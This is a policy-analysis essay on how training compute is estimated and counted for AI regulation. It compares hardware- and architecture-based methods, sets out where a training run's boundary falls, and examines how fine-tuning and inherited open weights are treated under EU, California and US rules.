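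The peak speed also has to be adjusted when a run mixes number formats. Suppose an H100 does half its operations in 16-bit and half in 8-bit, where it runs twice as fast. The right peak is the harmonic mean of the two speeds, about 1,319 teraFLOP/s, because the chip spends twice as long on the 16-bit half. When a chip uses several formats and their operations can't be separated, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak of the shortest format. In this example that would overstate the total by half, but they accept overstatement as the cautious choice.

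### Utilisation as a circular measurement

Developers usually calculate utilisation from the architecture. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the operations per token and divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. The result is called model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU:

U = (6P × D/L) / (N × H)

If we put this definition of utilisation into N × L × H × U, the chips and the time cancel and leave 6PD. The hardware-based estimate is then the same as the architecture-based estimate, including any mistakes in it. This is a serious problem for regulators who want to check one method against the other. Erben and colleagues recommend that check, but they also define utilisation this way.

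Counters on Nvidia chips can provide an independent estimate of utilisation. They record the share of clock cycles spent on matrix multiplication, which Pedersen and colleagues multiply by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. This method exposed the mistake in the mixture-of-experts job, where the training software reported 54% utilisation and the counters gave 26%. Pedersen and colleagues found a similar error in jobs with several types of layer, which the software had treated as a single type.

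Across all 608 jobs, the counters and the software gave almost the same average. For individual jobs, the two estimates differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical value. The average difference was smaller on large jobs, at less than five points for those with 768 chips or more. Nvidia makes the chips and wrote the study, but the result is plausible. The largest disagreements came from software errors that its engineers could find and fix.

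Counters are also biased, because they record everything the chip does. Chips multiply matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill any incomplete block with zeros. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, this padding added 2–3% on average and up to about 9%. Work that the chip does twice adds much more.

### Recomputed activations

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, but a large model produces too many to keep in memory. Developers therefore often store only a few and recalculate the rest when the backward pass needs them. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) calls this full recomputation when the chip stores only the activations at the boundaries between layers.

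Full recomputation repeats nearly the whole forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token. The chip then does eight operations instead of the six in the formula, a third more. Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation made their training runs 30–40% longer. They removed more than 90% of that extra time by recomputing only selected activations and dividing the rest among the chips.

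The Frontier Model Forum says developers should not count recomputation, because it saves memory without making the model more capable. The Commission says they "need not" count it. That wording leaves a choice, so two developers with identical runs could both follow the Commission's guidelines and still report totals a third apart.

An architecture-based estimate automatically excludes recomputation. A hardware-based one tends to include it, because the extra work takes chip time. Korthikanti and colleagues trained a 530-billion-parameter model at 54.2% MFU with their method and 42.1% with full recomputation. Assuming 50% for both runs would make the estimated total 29% higher for the slower one, even though the training was the same. Using the measured MFU removes this difference, but using utilisation from chip counters would reintroduce it. A counting convention that accepts counters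 therefore needs a rule for subtracting recomputation.

### The case of Model H

The Commission's other hardware-based example is "Model H", the run of 370,000 H100-hours that it estimates at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, again assuming 50% utilisation. The Commission doesn't name the model, but the chip-hours and 1 billion parameters match those in *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, Meta's model card for a small open model from September 2024.

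The card also gives the numbers needed for the other method, 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens. With these, 6PD is about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a tenth of the Commission's figure and falls below the 10^23 line, while the Commission's figure is above it. The two estimates would agree only if the chips had run at 5% of their peak speed.

Utilisation was probably well below 50%, since small models are harder to run efficiently on many chips. But even 25% would leave a fivefold gap. Some of the chip time may have gone on work that 6PD doesn't cover:

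- The card mentions pruning, which means cutting down a larger network. Any training on the network before it reached its final size would have cost more per token.
- The token count covers pre-training only, while the hours may include several rounds of post-training.
- The model accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and training on long texts adds attention work.

Meta also used outputs from two larger models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, as training targets. Generating those outputs is a less likely explanation for the gap, because the card lists the time spent on it in a separate column. The "up to" in the token count doesn't explain the gap, since fewer tokens would widen it.

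The published figures aren't enough to determine which of these mattered most. The discrepancy affects the Commission's case for its 10^23 figure, which rests on eight examples of models with roughly a billion parameters. Model H has the highest total of the eight by the Commission's method and would have the lowest by 6PD. Most of the other examples are still above 10^23, so they still support the figure, but the Commission could have caught the discrepancy by doing both calculations.

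### Reporting both estimates

Disagreements as large as Model H's seem to be unusual. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database, for models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both methods. The two estimates in each pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The R² was 0.897, meaning that one set of estimates accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other.

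The R² is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because when models differ in compute by orders of magnitude, two rough methods will rank them similarly even if they disagree about each one. The standard deviation is more informative, and it is hard to reconcile with the study's statement elsewhere that the methods differ by at most a factor of two. The sample is also small and over-represents developers who keep and publish good records.

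Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare the geometric mean, the square root of their product, with the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one. In the study's annex, which is meant as model guidance, they instead specify the harmonic mean, which is twice the product divided by the sum. The two means are almost the same for a typical pair of estimates. But for estimates of 6 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.1 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.2 × 10^24, so the model would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 under the main text's rule but not under the annex's.

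It is better to report both estimates than to average them, because a large gap usually means that someone has made a mistake or left something out, and the average keeps part of the error. For Model H, the geometric mean is 2.1 × 10^23, which matches neither calculation. A regulator would learn more from the separate inputs (parameters, tokens, chip-hours and the method used to measure utilisation) and could then ask about any large gap between the estimates.

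Experts disagree about which method a regulator should choose if it can use only one. The Forum calls the architecture method "more precise and often preferable", and Epoch AI also prefers it when enough information is available, because it avoids guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method, which is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. But it can't separate activities that share the same chips, so it is better suited to a rule that counts everything than to one with many exemptions. Hardware failures also make record-keeping harder. With 100,000 chips, one occurs about every 30 minutes, and Erben and colleagues suggest accepting averages for the cluster instead of logs for each chip.

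### How much error the rules allow

The Commission lets developers use any method as long as, in their best judgement, the total is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 could have a true total of 1.04 × 10^25 and be within the margin. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

The Frontier Model Forum allows simplifications in the calculation, such as ignoring embeddings or the small network that assigns tokens to experts, if together they change the total by less than 5%. The limit applies only to these simplifications. By that standard, 6PD was slightly too rough for Llama 3.1 405B, where it was off by about 6%.

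Erben and colleagues use 20% differently, proposing that developers need not track activities in detail if those activities together take less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks. They chose the figure by rounding up the 18% difference that remained after averaging a typical pair of estimates. That treats a known omission like random error, although an omission always lowers the total. If a developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 left out 19% of it, it would report 9.7 × 10^24.

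Outsiders have to accept much larger errors. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is probably within a factor of three. When developers disclose very little, it may infer compute from a model's benchmark scores.

A 30% margin is reasonable for a developer with full records, but it is too tight for the Commission's own shortcut. An assumed utilisation of 50% stays within the margin only if the true value is between 35% and 65%. The Beam run and the average Nvidia job were both well below that range, so a developer with similar utilisation who copied the Commission's worked examples would overstate the total by a factor of two or more.

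## The boundary of a training run

Neither estimation method specifies which work to include. For Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, the final training runs took 1.49 million hours of chip time. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, also measured the work before those runs, such as searches for good settings, trial versions and failed runs, which took another 6.85 million hours. Generating and filtering training data took another 4.9 million hours on a slower type of chip.

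The boundary of a training run separates the work that counts toward a model's training compute from the work treated as overhead. There are three main proposals for where to draw it.

### Three principles

Erben and colleagues draw the narrowest boundary. They ask two questions about each activity:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs for this particular model that depend on the model's current state?

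If the answer to either question is yes, the work counts. Work that produces something reusable is excluded because it isn't an investment in any one model. For example, a cleaned dataset can be used to train any number of models, so the compute used to clean it isn't counted.

Paragraph 119 of the European Commission's guidelines instead tells developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This rule follows the preamble to the AI Act and covers some compute that Erben and colleagues leave out, such as the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The Commission then lists some optional exceptions.

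The Commission's wide boundary applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, paragraph 118 limits training compute to work "directly contributing to parameter updates". The same model can therefore have two official totals, a narrow one to compare with 10^23 and a wide one to compare with 10^25.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute the developer uses on the project, even if the final model didn't strictly need the work or use its results. They want to prevent gaming, since exempting an activity gives developers near a threshold a reason to do more of their work under that heading. They would still exempt open resources that the developer got for free from others, and some safety work.

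The Frontier Model Forum gives specific rules without a general principle, and those rules are closest to the narrow boundary.

The table shows how the four documents apply to the hard cases. A rollout is an answer the model generates for scoring during reinforcement learning, and a reward model is a second network that scores it. Casper and colleagues don't name every item, but their principle covers most of them.

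| Work | Frontier Model Forum | Commission, for 10^25 | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded branches | Out | Out if they only taught people something | Out | In |
| Failed experiments | Out if they are versions of the model | Out | Out | In |
| Evaluations | Silent | Out if purely diagnostic | Not named; out by both questions | In, except tests for risks to society |
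| Rollouts | Silent | Not named; in by the general rule | In | In |
| Training a reward model | Silent | Out | Out, unless the two models train each other | In |
| Running a reward model | Silent | Not named; in by the general rule | In | In |
| Merged models | In if trained further together | In | In, with a shared base counted once | In |
| Separate models sold as one system | Each on its own | Silent | Each on its own | Silent |
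| Safety training | Silent | Not named; in because it updates parameters | In | Out if it adds no capability |

### Discarded branches and evaluations

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep one. The Forum doesn't count the compute used to train the rejected versions because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare them to earlier research in the field, which also helps a developer but isn't counted. Casper and colleagues reply that trying several versions and picking the best is an integral part of making the model.

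*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a typical case. In the fine-tuning stage, the team tried four learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the parameters, and ran each on 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 chip-hours. If a developer keeps only one of four such models, the narrow boundary includes about 9,200 of those hours.

It isn't clear whether the Commission would count the other three runs. For synthetic data, it says that a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because the choice required all of them. The same argument applies to choosing one of four models. But the Commission also exempts compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", and a rejected model could fall under that. The exemption is harder to apply if software picks the model, since no human needs to learn anything.

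Evaluations raise a similar problem. The Commission exempts "purely diagnostic" ones, which clearly covers a final safety test. But developers also evaluate checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) during post-training and may release whichever scores best, so these evaluations improve the released model. They can also use a lot of compute, because reasoning models write long answers to test questions. *Olmo 3* reports that evaluations take a larger share of compute in post-training than in earlier stages. A common standard could exempt all evaluations, which would be easier than judging the purpose of each one.

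### Merged models and systems of models

Developers can merge several trained models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train any shared ancestor once, then add the compute used to train each model separately. Under this rule, averaging checkpoints from a single run adds almost no compute, because each checkpoint's total already includes the training that produced the earlier ones.

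When trained models become the starting point for a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count the largest total among the original models instead of the sum. They reason that combining existing abilities doesn't necessarily create new ones. Suppose a developer trains ten models separately, each with 10^25 FLOP. Before any further training, the total would be 10^26 FLOP if the developer averaged the models, using the sum, but 10^25 FLOP if it made them into experts. Erben and colleagues accept that the rule for experts could be abused and suggest revisiting it if that happens. The Commission avoids the inconsistency by counting the training of all the combined parameters in both cases.

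A product can also use several models without merging them, such as a chat model with a separate safety filter, or a router that sends each question to the most suitable model. The Forum counts these as separate models unless the developer has trained them together at least partly. Erben and colleagues agree, because they count compute by the parameters it changes, and routing changes none. They grant that such a system can outperform any of its parts, but they think it is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that all its parts lack. The rule is simple, but separate totals tell a regulator little about what the whole product can do.

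### Rollouts

Generating a rollout is inference, the same computation that a finished model runs for a customer, so a rule that counted training but not inference would miss it.

Rollouts count under Erben and colleagues' second question because they depend on the model's current state. Answers from an older version of the model reflect that version's mistakes, so they are less useful for correcting the current version's mistakes.

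Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Learning from that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Playing therefore took about 540 times as much compute as learning, and a count that left it out would miss more than 99.8% of the total.

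The ratio is much lower for a language model that simply writes an answer. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts two operations per parameter per token for generating a rollout, which takes one forward pass, and the usual six for learning from it, for a total of eight. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model over each rollout to stop the new version from drifting too far, which adds two more.

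A developer who applied the ordinary 6PD formula to reinforcement learning would miss the compute used to generate rollouts, which is a quarter of the total, or more if some rollouts are discarded. If the developer generates 100 equally long answers and trains on 10, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each token used in training, and training takes six, so generation is 77% of the total.

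Generation takes an even larger share when measured in chip time. Morrison and colleagues found that generating rollouts for Olmo 3 took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step, and that the chips assigned to training sat idle about 75% of the time. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token, so most of the chip's capacity for arithmetic goes unused.

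Hardware-based estimates are unreliable for reinforcement learning. The last stages of post-training for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which were mostly reinforcement learning, took about 97,000 chip-hours on H100s. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, that would be 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. But the model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of rollouts. At eight operations per parameter per token, the total is 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/36 of the hardware-based estimate. The lower figure leaves out discarded rollouts and attention operations, but these are unlikely to explain most of the gap, so the chips probably ran at a few per cent of their peak speed.

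That is consistent with *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which assumes in its appendix that utilisation in reinforcement learning is 1–10%. Its main text gives 5–20%, so Denain and Wu also seem unsure of the figure. A counting convention should require either an architecture-based estimate for reinforcement learning or a measured utilisation, never an assumed one.

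### How large reinforcement learning has become

When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 the group estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the training compute for leading models. Public figures since then vary widely, partly because developers measure the share differently.

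*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the chip time for one of the first open reasoning models. An experimental version, R1-Zero, took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours. R1 itself took the same chips about 80 hours, plus 5,000 chip-hours to create fine-tuning data. Both started from DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, as *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) notes. All the listed work on R1 and R1-Zero comes to about 5% of that, or 1.6% if R1-Zero is counted as a separate model outside the boundary.

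Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues both give a much higher figure for DeepSeek, about 20%, which looks too high. A fifth of V3's roughly 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP is 5.8 × 10^23. In 198 hours, 512 H800s running at their full 16-bit speed could do only 3.6 × 10^23. In 8-bit, they would have needed about 80% utilisation, which is implausible for reinforcement learning.

The share is higher for Thomson, which the information company Thomson Reuters built by further training an existing open model. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used the Commission's hardware method and reported 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger version, excluding the original model's training. Reinforcement learning accounts for 44% of this total. About 6% of the total came from 32 chips that ran other language models as judges throughout both stages of reinforcement learning.

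That 44% depends heavily on utilisation. Chen and colleagues used 35% for the first stage of reinforcement learning and 56% for the second, based on widely varying measurements from a smaller model. They applied the same rates to the judges, although judging is a different kind of work. If all these chips had run at 10% of peak, the top of the range in Denain and Wu's appendix, reinforcement learning would have been about 14% of the total.

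| Model | Work included | Share | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning and creating fine-tuning data, relative to V3's training | 5% | Chip-hours |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Preference training and reinforcement learning, out of all final training | 8% | Chip-hours |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | Reinforcement learning and judges, out of the work done on the open model | 44% | FLOP, with estimated utilisation |

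These models are all open or built on an open model, so they may be a poor guide to the largest closed models. Some evidence suggests that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the compute budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for a model with 20 million parameters was 5% of a small budget and 32% of a larger one. But that model is tiny, and some results for the larger models in the experiment barely improved with more reinforcement learning.

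Even a small share of compute used for reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on GPT-4o using less than 10% as much compute again. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%, although o1 also spent longer on each answer. Epoch AI thinks the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if used for more pre-training. A compute total can therefore understate the effect of reinforcement learning even if it includes rollouts, because it counts an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training, and leaving rollouts out would make this worse.

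### Reward models and other auxiliary models

Auxiliary models that help train the main one, such as reward models, add compute both when the developer trains them and when they run. Epoch AI points out that a developer might generate millions of answers just to train a reward model.

The Commission exempts the training of auxiliary models. Erben and colleagues also mostly exclude it, because nobody knows how to measure how much an auxiliary model's training contributes to the main model's abilities. They do count the compute used to run a frozen model that scores the main model's current answers. The Commission doesn't mention this compute, but its general rule seems to include it, and Chen and colleagues read the guidelines that way when they counted the compute used to run Thomson's judges.

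The two approaches differ when the auxiliary model learns alongside the main one. Some forms of reinforcement learning use a value function, a second network that predicts how well an unfinished answer will score. It learns from the main model's rollouts, and its predictions guide the main model's training. Erben and colleagues count both networks when two models train each other in this way, while the Commission explicitly exempts value functions. If the value function is as large as the main model, counting its training adds six operations per parameter per token to the main model's eight, which raises the total for that stage by 75%.

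Researchers also set their own boundaries. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) compares training methods at equal compute but leaves out the computation of rewards, the arithmetic that adjusts the parameters, and periodic evaluations. This works for comparing two methods within one experiment, but the figure would be misleading in a database next to totals that include those things.

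### Should safety work be exempt?

If safety work counts towards a threshold, a developer just below it has a reason to do less of that work. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt activities that only reduce risks to society and don't make the model more capable. Their examples are removing child abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for threats to national security. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that outsiders could audit.

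Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety techniques from the compute count. They argue that these techniques often improve capability too, and that exemptions based on a technique's purpose make the count less coherent. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and mention "safetywashing", which means presenting capability work as safety work.

Thomson's reinforcement learning shows how hard it can be to separate safety training from other training. One reward penalised claims that the cited documents didn't support, which reduces the risk that a lawyer relies on a false citation and also makes the model better at legal research. Another reward trained the model to follow a written set of principles on contested political issues, and penalised both biased answers and unnecessary refusals. Chen and colleagues used rewards like these together in the same stages of training,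 so it would be impossible to tell from a log of chip-hours how much of the work was for safety.

The disputed amounts of compute have also been small where developers have published them. Before the main training of the larger Thomson model, a separate stage changed the values that the open model had learned. This stage took 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about 0.1% of the total for the work that followed. Erben and colleagues calculate that preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for the open model Tülu 405B, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model. The preference training raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

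At that scale, counting safety training is unlikely to push a model over a threshold, so developers have little incentive to skip it, and an exemption would mostly create disputes. Testing can use a lot of compute, but the Commission already leaves it out. The case for an exemption would be stronger if safety training came to account for a substantial share of reinforcement learning compute.

### Completeness and its costs

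The wide boundary gives much higher totals. For Olmo 3, counting development as well as the final runs multiplies the chip-hours by 5.6. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, they estimate 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax) over roughly comparable periods. These are shares of spending, and experiments usually run less efficiently than final training, so the gap in FLOP is probably smaller.

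Most of that extra work doesn't belong to any single model. The Olmo 3 experiments supported models of two sizes, each in two variants, so a total for one model would need a rule for dividing the experiments' compute among them. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will be unclear, such as basic research that later turns out to be useful. They would handle these with itemised reports and reasonable estimates, but they don't propose a formula for dividing the compute.

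Morrison and colleagues argue that their own figures show detailed accounting is practical, even for a project with many stages. But it is hard to do afterwards. *KPHarness* (2026) can give only a minimum of 14,800 chip-hours for a much smaller project, partly because training attempts that crashed early left nothing in the surviving logs. Erben and colleagues are more worried about the burden of monitoring and would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities.

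A more serious objection to the wide boundary is that two identical models could have very different totals. A developer who tries hundreds of ideas before finding a good recipe would report far more compute than a competitor who read about the recipe and used it straight away. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to show this pattern, because they should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, so the evidence is thin. The problem for a capability threshold doesn't depend on how common the pattern is, because the scaling laws that justify such thresholds relate capability to the compute used in a training run, not to the compute used to find the recipe.

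Casper and colleagues identify a weakness in the narrow boundary, which is that work outside it does not count toward the threshold. Developers can be expected to notice this, so Casper and colleagues warn of "creative compliance". Erben and colleagues also accept that every definition creates an incentive to satisfy its wording while avoiding its purpose.

The better compromise is to use the narrow boundary for the threshold, including all rollouts and the running of reward models, and to require a separate figure for everything else. Morrison and colleagues suggest a simple version, in which developers report development compute as a multiple of the final run. If a company's multiple rose from five to fifteen, a regulator could notice without dividing shared experiments precisely, and could then ask what the company had moved outside the boundary.

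## Fine-tuning an existing model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on narrower data. It uses the same basic operations as pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the two differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

A counting convention needs a rule on whether fine-tuning adds to the original model's total. A law also needs a rule on when fine-tuning creates a new model, because the company that did the fine-tuning may then have to test and document the new model. Fine-tuning compute can count towards a model's total without making the company that added it responsible for the model.

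### What the laws include

Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could have used that gap. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10^25. A single run of 1.3 × 10^26 would have exceeded the order's threshold of 10^26, but neither step would have done so alone. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have left the same gap, because its separate threshold for fine-tuning apparently would have applied only if the starting model had already passed 10^26.

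The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explicitly counts compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also interprets the count as cumulative. The bill's wording does not require the preceding model to be the developer's own.

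However, the same law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train such a model. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, because the two runs total 1.1 × 10^26 operations. But on the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used more than 10^26. Nobody would then have to publish a safety report on the model. A court could avoid this outcome by attributing the original run to the second company, but the law's text doesn't clearly support that.

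In the EU, recital 111 of the AI Act lists fine-tuning among the activities that count if they happen "prior to deployment". Read alone, that might exclude training after release. In its guidelines, however, the European Commission treats all later training by the same provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for a model) as part of the same model's life, whether it happens before or after release. It expects the provider to keep monitoring the total. A company that releases a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps training it could therefore cross the EU's threshold months later.

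### The one-third rule

Under a separate Commission test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test is indicative, so the Commission can depart from it in a particular case.

The Commission chose a relative figure because the same training takes more compute on a larger model. Under the standard formula, training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes 6PD operations, and training it further on D′ tokens takes 6PD′. The ratio is D′/D, so for ordinary fine-tuning of every parameter, the rule depends only on whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

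Suppose a company starts from an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. The company trains the model on another 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 13% of the original compute, less than a third, so the company doesn't become a provider.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, the Commission substitutes a fixed value:

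- For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The 70-billion-parameter model is below 10^25, so the lower value would normally apply. The company's 8.4 × 10^23 is 25 times that value, so it would become a provider for doing the same training. The fallback therefore gives modifiers a reason to look for the original figures. Oddly, it also lets a company without them use a hundred times more compute before becoming a provider if the original model is in the riskier class.

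A new provider usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the new provider must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Under the one-third rule, a company can push another company's model past the 10^25 FLOP threshold without becoming a provider. If it adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the company isn't a provider, and the original developer had no part in the training that crossed the threshold. This can happen with any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

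### The argument that fine-tuning is too small to matter

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. Scaling laws describe that stage best, and a regulator would otherwise have to measure a model again after every round of fine-tuning. This would be a serious burden because there are so many modified models. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

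Erben and colleagues estimate the compute used for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learns from example answers. At 1,000 tokens per example, each example takes 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 1,000, or 2.43 × 10^15 FLOP. The fine-tuning had about 9,000 steps, and Erben and colleagues guessed from the pre-training batch size that each step used 16,000 examples. That comes to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used for pre-training. Fine-tuning batches are often smaller than pre-training batches, so the true share may be lower.

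Fine-tuning can change a model considerably with little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% as much compute as its original training. The gain was in one narrow skill, and most research that Pistillo and Villalobos cite suggests that fine-tuning rarely creates new general abilities.

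Pistillo and Villalobos propose a compromise in which fine-tuning counts only if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, in one step or several. They derive this from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Because loss varies randomly by about 1%, they take a 2% fall as the smallest reliable sign of improvement. A fall of that size requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute, which they round up to 15% extra. By the same formula, the Commission's extra third would lower the loss by about 4%.

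The 15% figure is better justified than the Commission's figure of one third, for which the guidelines give no calculation. But it is based on when an improvement becomes detectable, which has no clear connection with danger, and it applies a law about pre-training to a different kind of training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* stresses that the relation between compute and capability differs between training techniques. The proposal also creates a sudden jump in the count. Fine-tuning a model that starts at 9 × 10^25 FLOP with 14% more compute leaves the official total unchanged, while using 16% more raises it to 1.04 × 10^26.

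### When the modification is larger than the original

Cursor, an American maker of programming software, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor added about three times as much compute as the original training used, or about nine times the Commission's limit. Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi, and Cursor attributes 85% of that model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning.

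Much of this work resembles pre-training more than ordinary fine-tuning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on a large dataset of mostly code, a shorter phase on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. In a test on a smaller model, continued pre-training improved the results of later reinforcement learning, so other companies have a reason to copy the approach.

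Cursor's percentages are uncertain because the company hasn't said how it counted compute. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) attributes the remark about Composer 2 to the same employee but describes the quarter as a share of pre-training, not of all compute. If Cursor compared chip-hours or costs, the share in FLOP could be much smaller, since chips do relatively little arithmetic per hour while generating rollouts. Cursor's addition would fall below the one-third limit only if it were overstated ninefold. That seems unlikely, given how much of the work was continued pre-training, but the hardware and architecture estimates for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning differed by more than a factor of nine.

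A rule that excludes fine-tuning would give Composer 2 the same total as Kimi K2.5, leaving out most of the compute used to train Composer 2. The 1% figure for Llama was a reasonable guide to large models in 2024, but it doesn't justify exempting fine-tuning permanently.

### Compute inherited from open weights

Cursor's case also raises the opposite question of whether the total for Composer 2 should include the compute Moonshot used. Moonshot published the model's weights (its parameters), so any company can start from them.

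When a developer builds on an existing model's weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train that model toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. This follows from its general rule of counting all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. Those capabilities don't depend on who paid for the training, and leaving out the earlier compute would let a company start from a very strong model and report almost no compute.

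Casper and colleagues would exclude freely available resources, which suits their aim of measuring a developer's own project. If a student spends an afternoon fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, a total that includes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used to train it doesn't measure the student's work. Casper and colleagues make an exception for a developer's own recent releases. Otherwise, a company could publish a base model, fine-tune it the next day and count only the fine-tuning.

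It can be hard to tell whether a resource was free. Anyone could download the weights of Kimi K2.5, but Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks as part of an "authorized commercial partnership", according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026). Casper and colleagues also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, which might bring Moonshot's compute back into Cursor's total. A common standard would have to specify whether "free" means that the weights are publicly available or that the developer paid nothing to use them.

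A regulator can count inherited compute only if it knows where the model came from. eWeek reports that Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after users found references to Kimi. One of Cursor's founders called the omission "a miss".

### Three modifiers in three countries

We can test these rules on a hypothetical chain of companies. A Chinese developer releases an open model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An American company trains it further and publishes the result, a French company does the same with the American version, and a South Korean company does the same with the French one. The table gives compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

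| Company | Compute added | Total with inherited compute | Total without it | Addition as a share of the model received | Addition as a share of the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| American | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 30% | 30% |
| French | 2.4 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 31% | 40% |
| South Korean | 3.0 | 13.2 | 3.0 | 29% | 50% |

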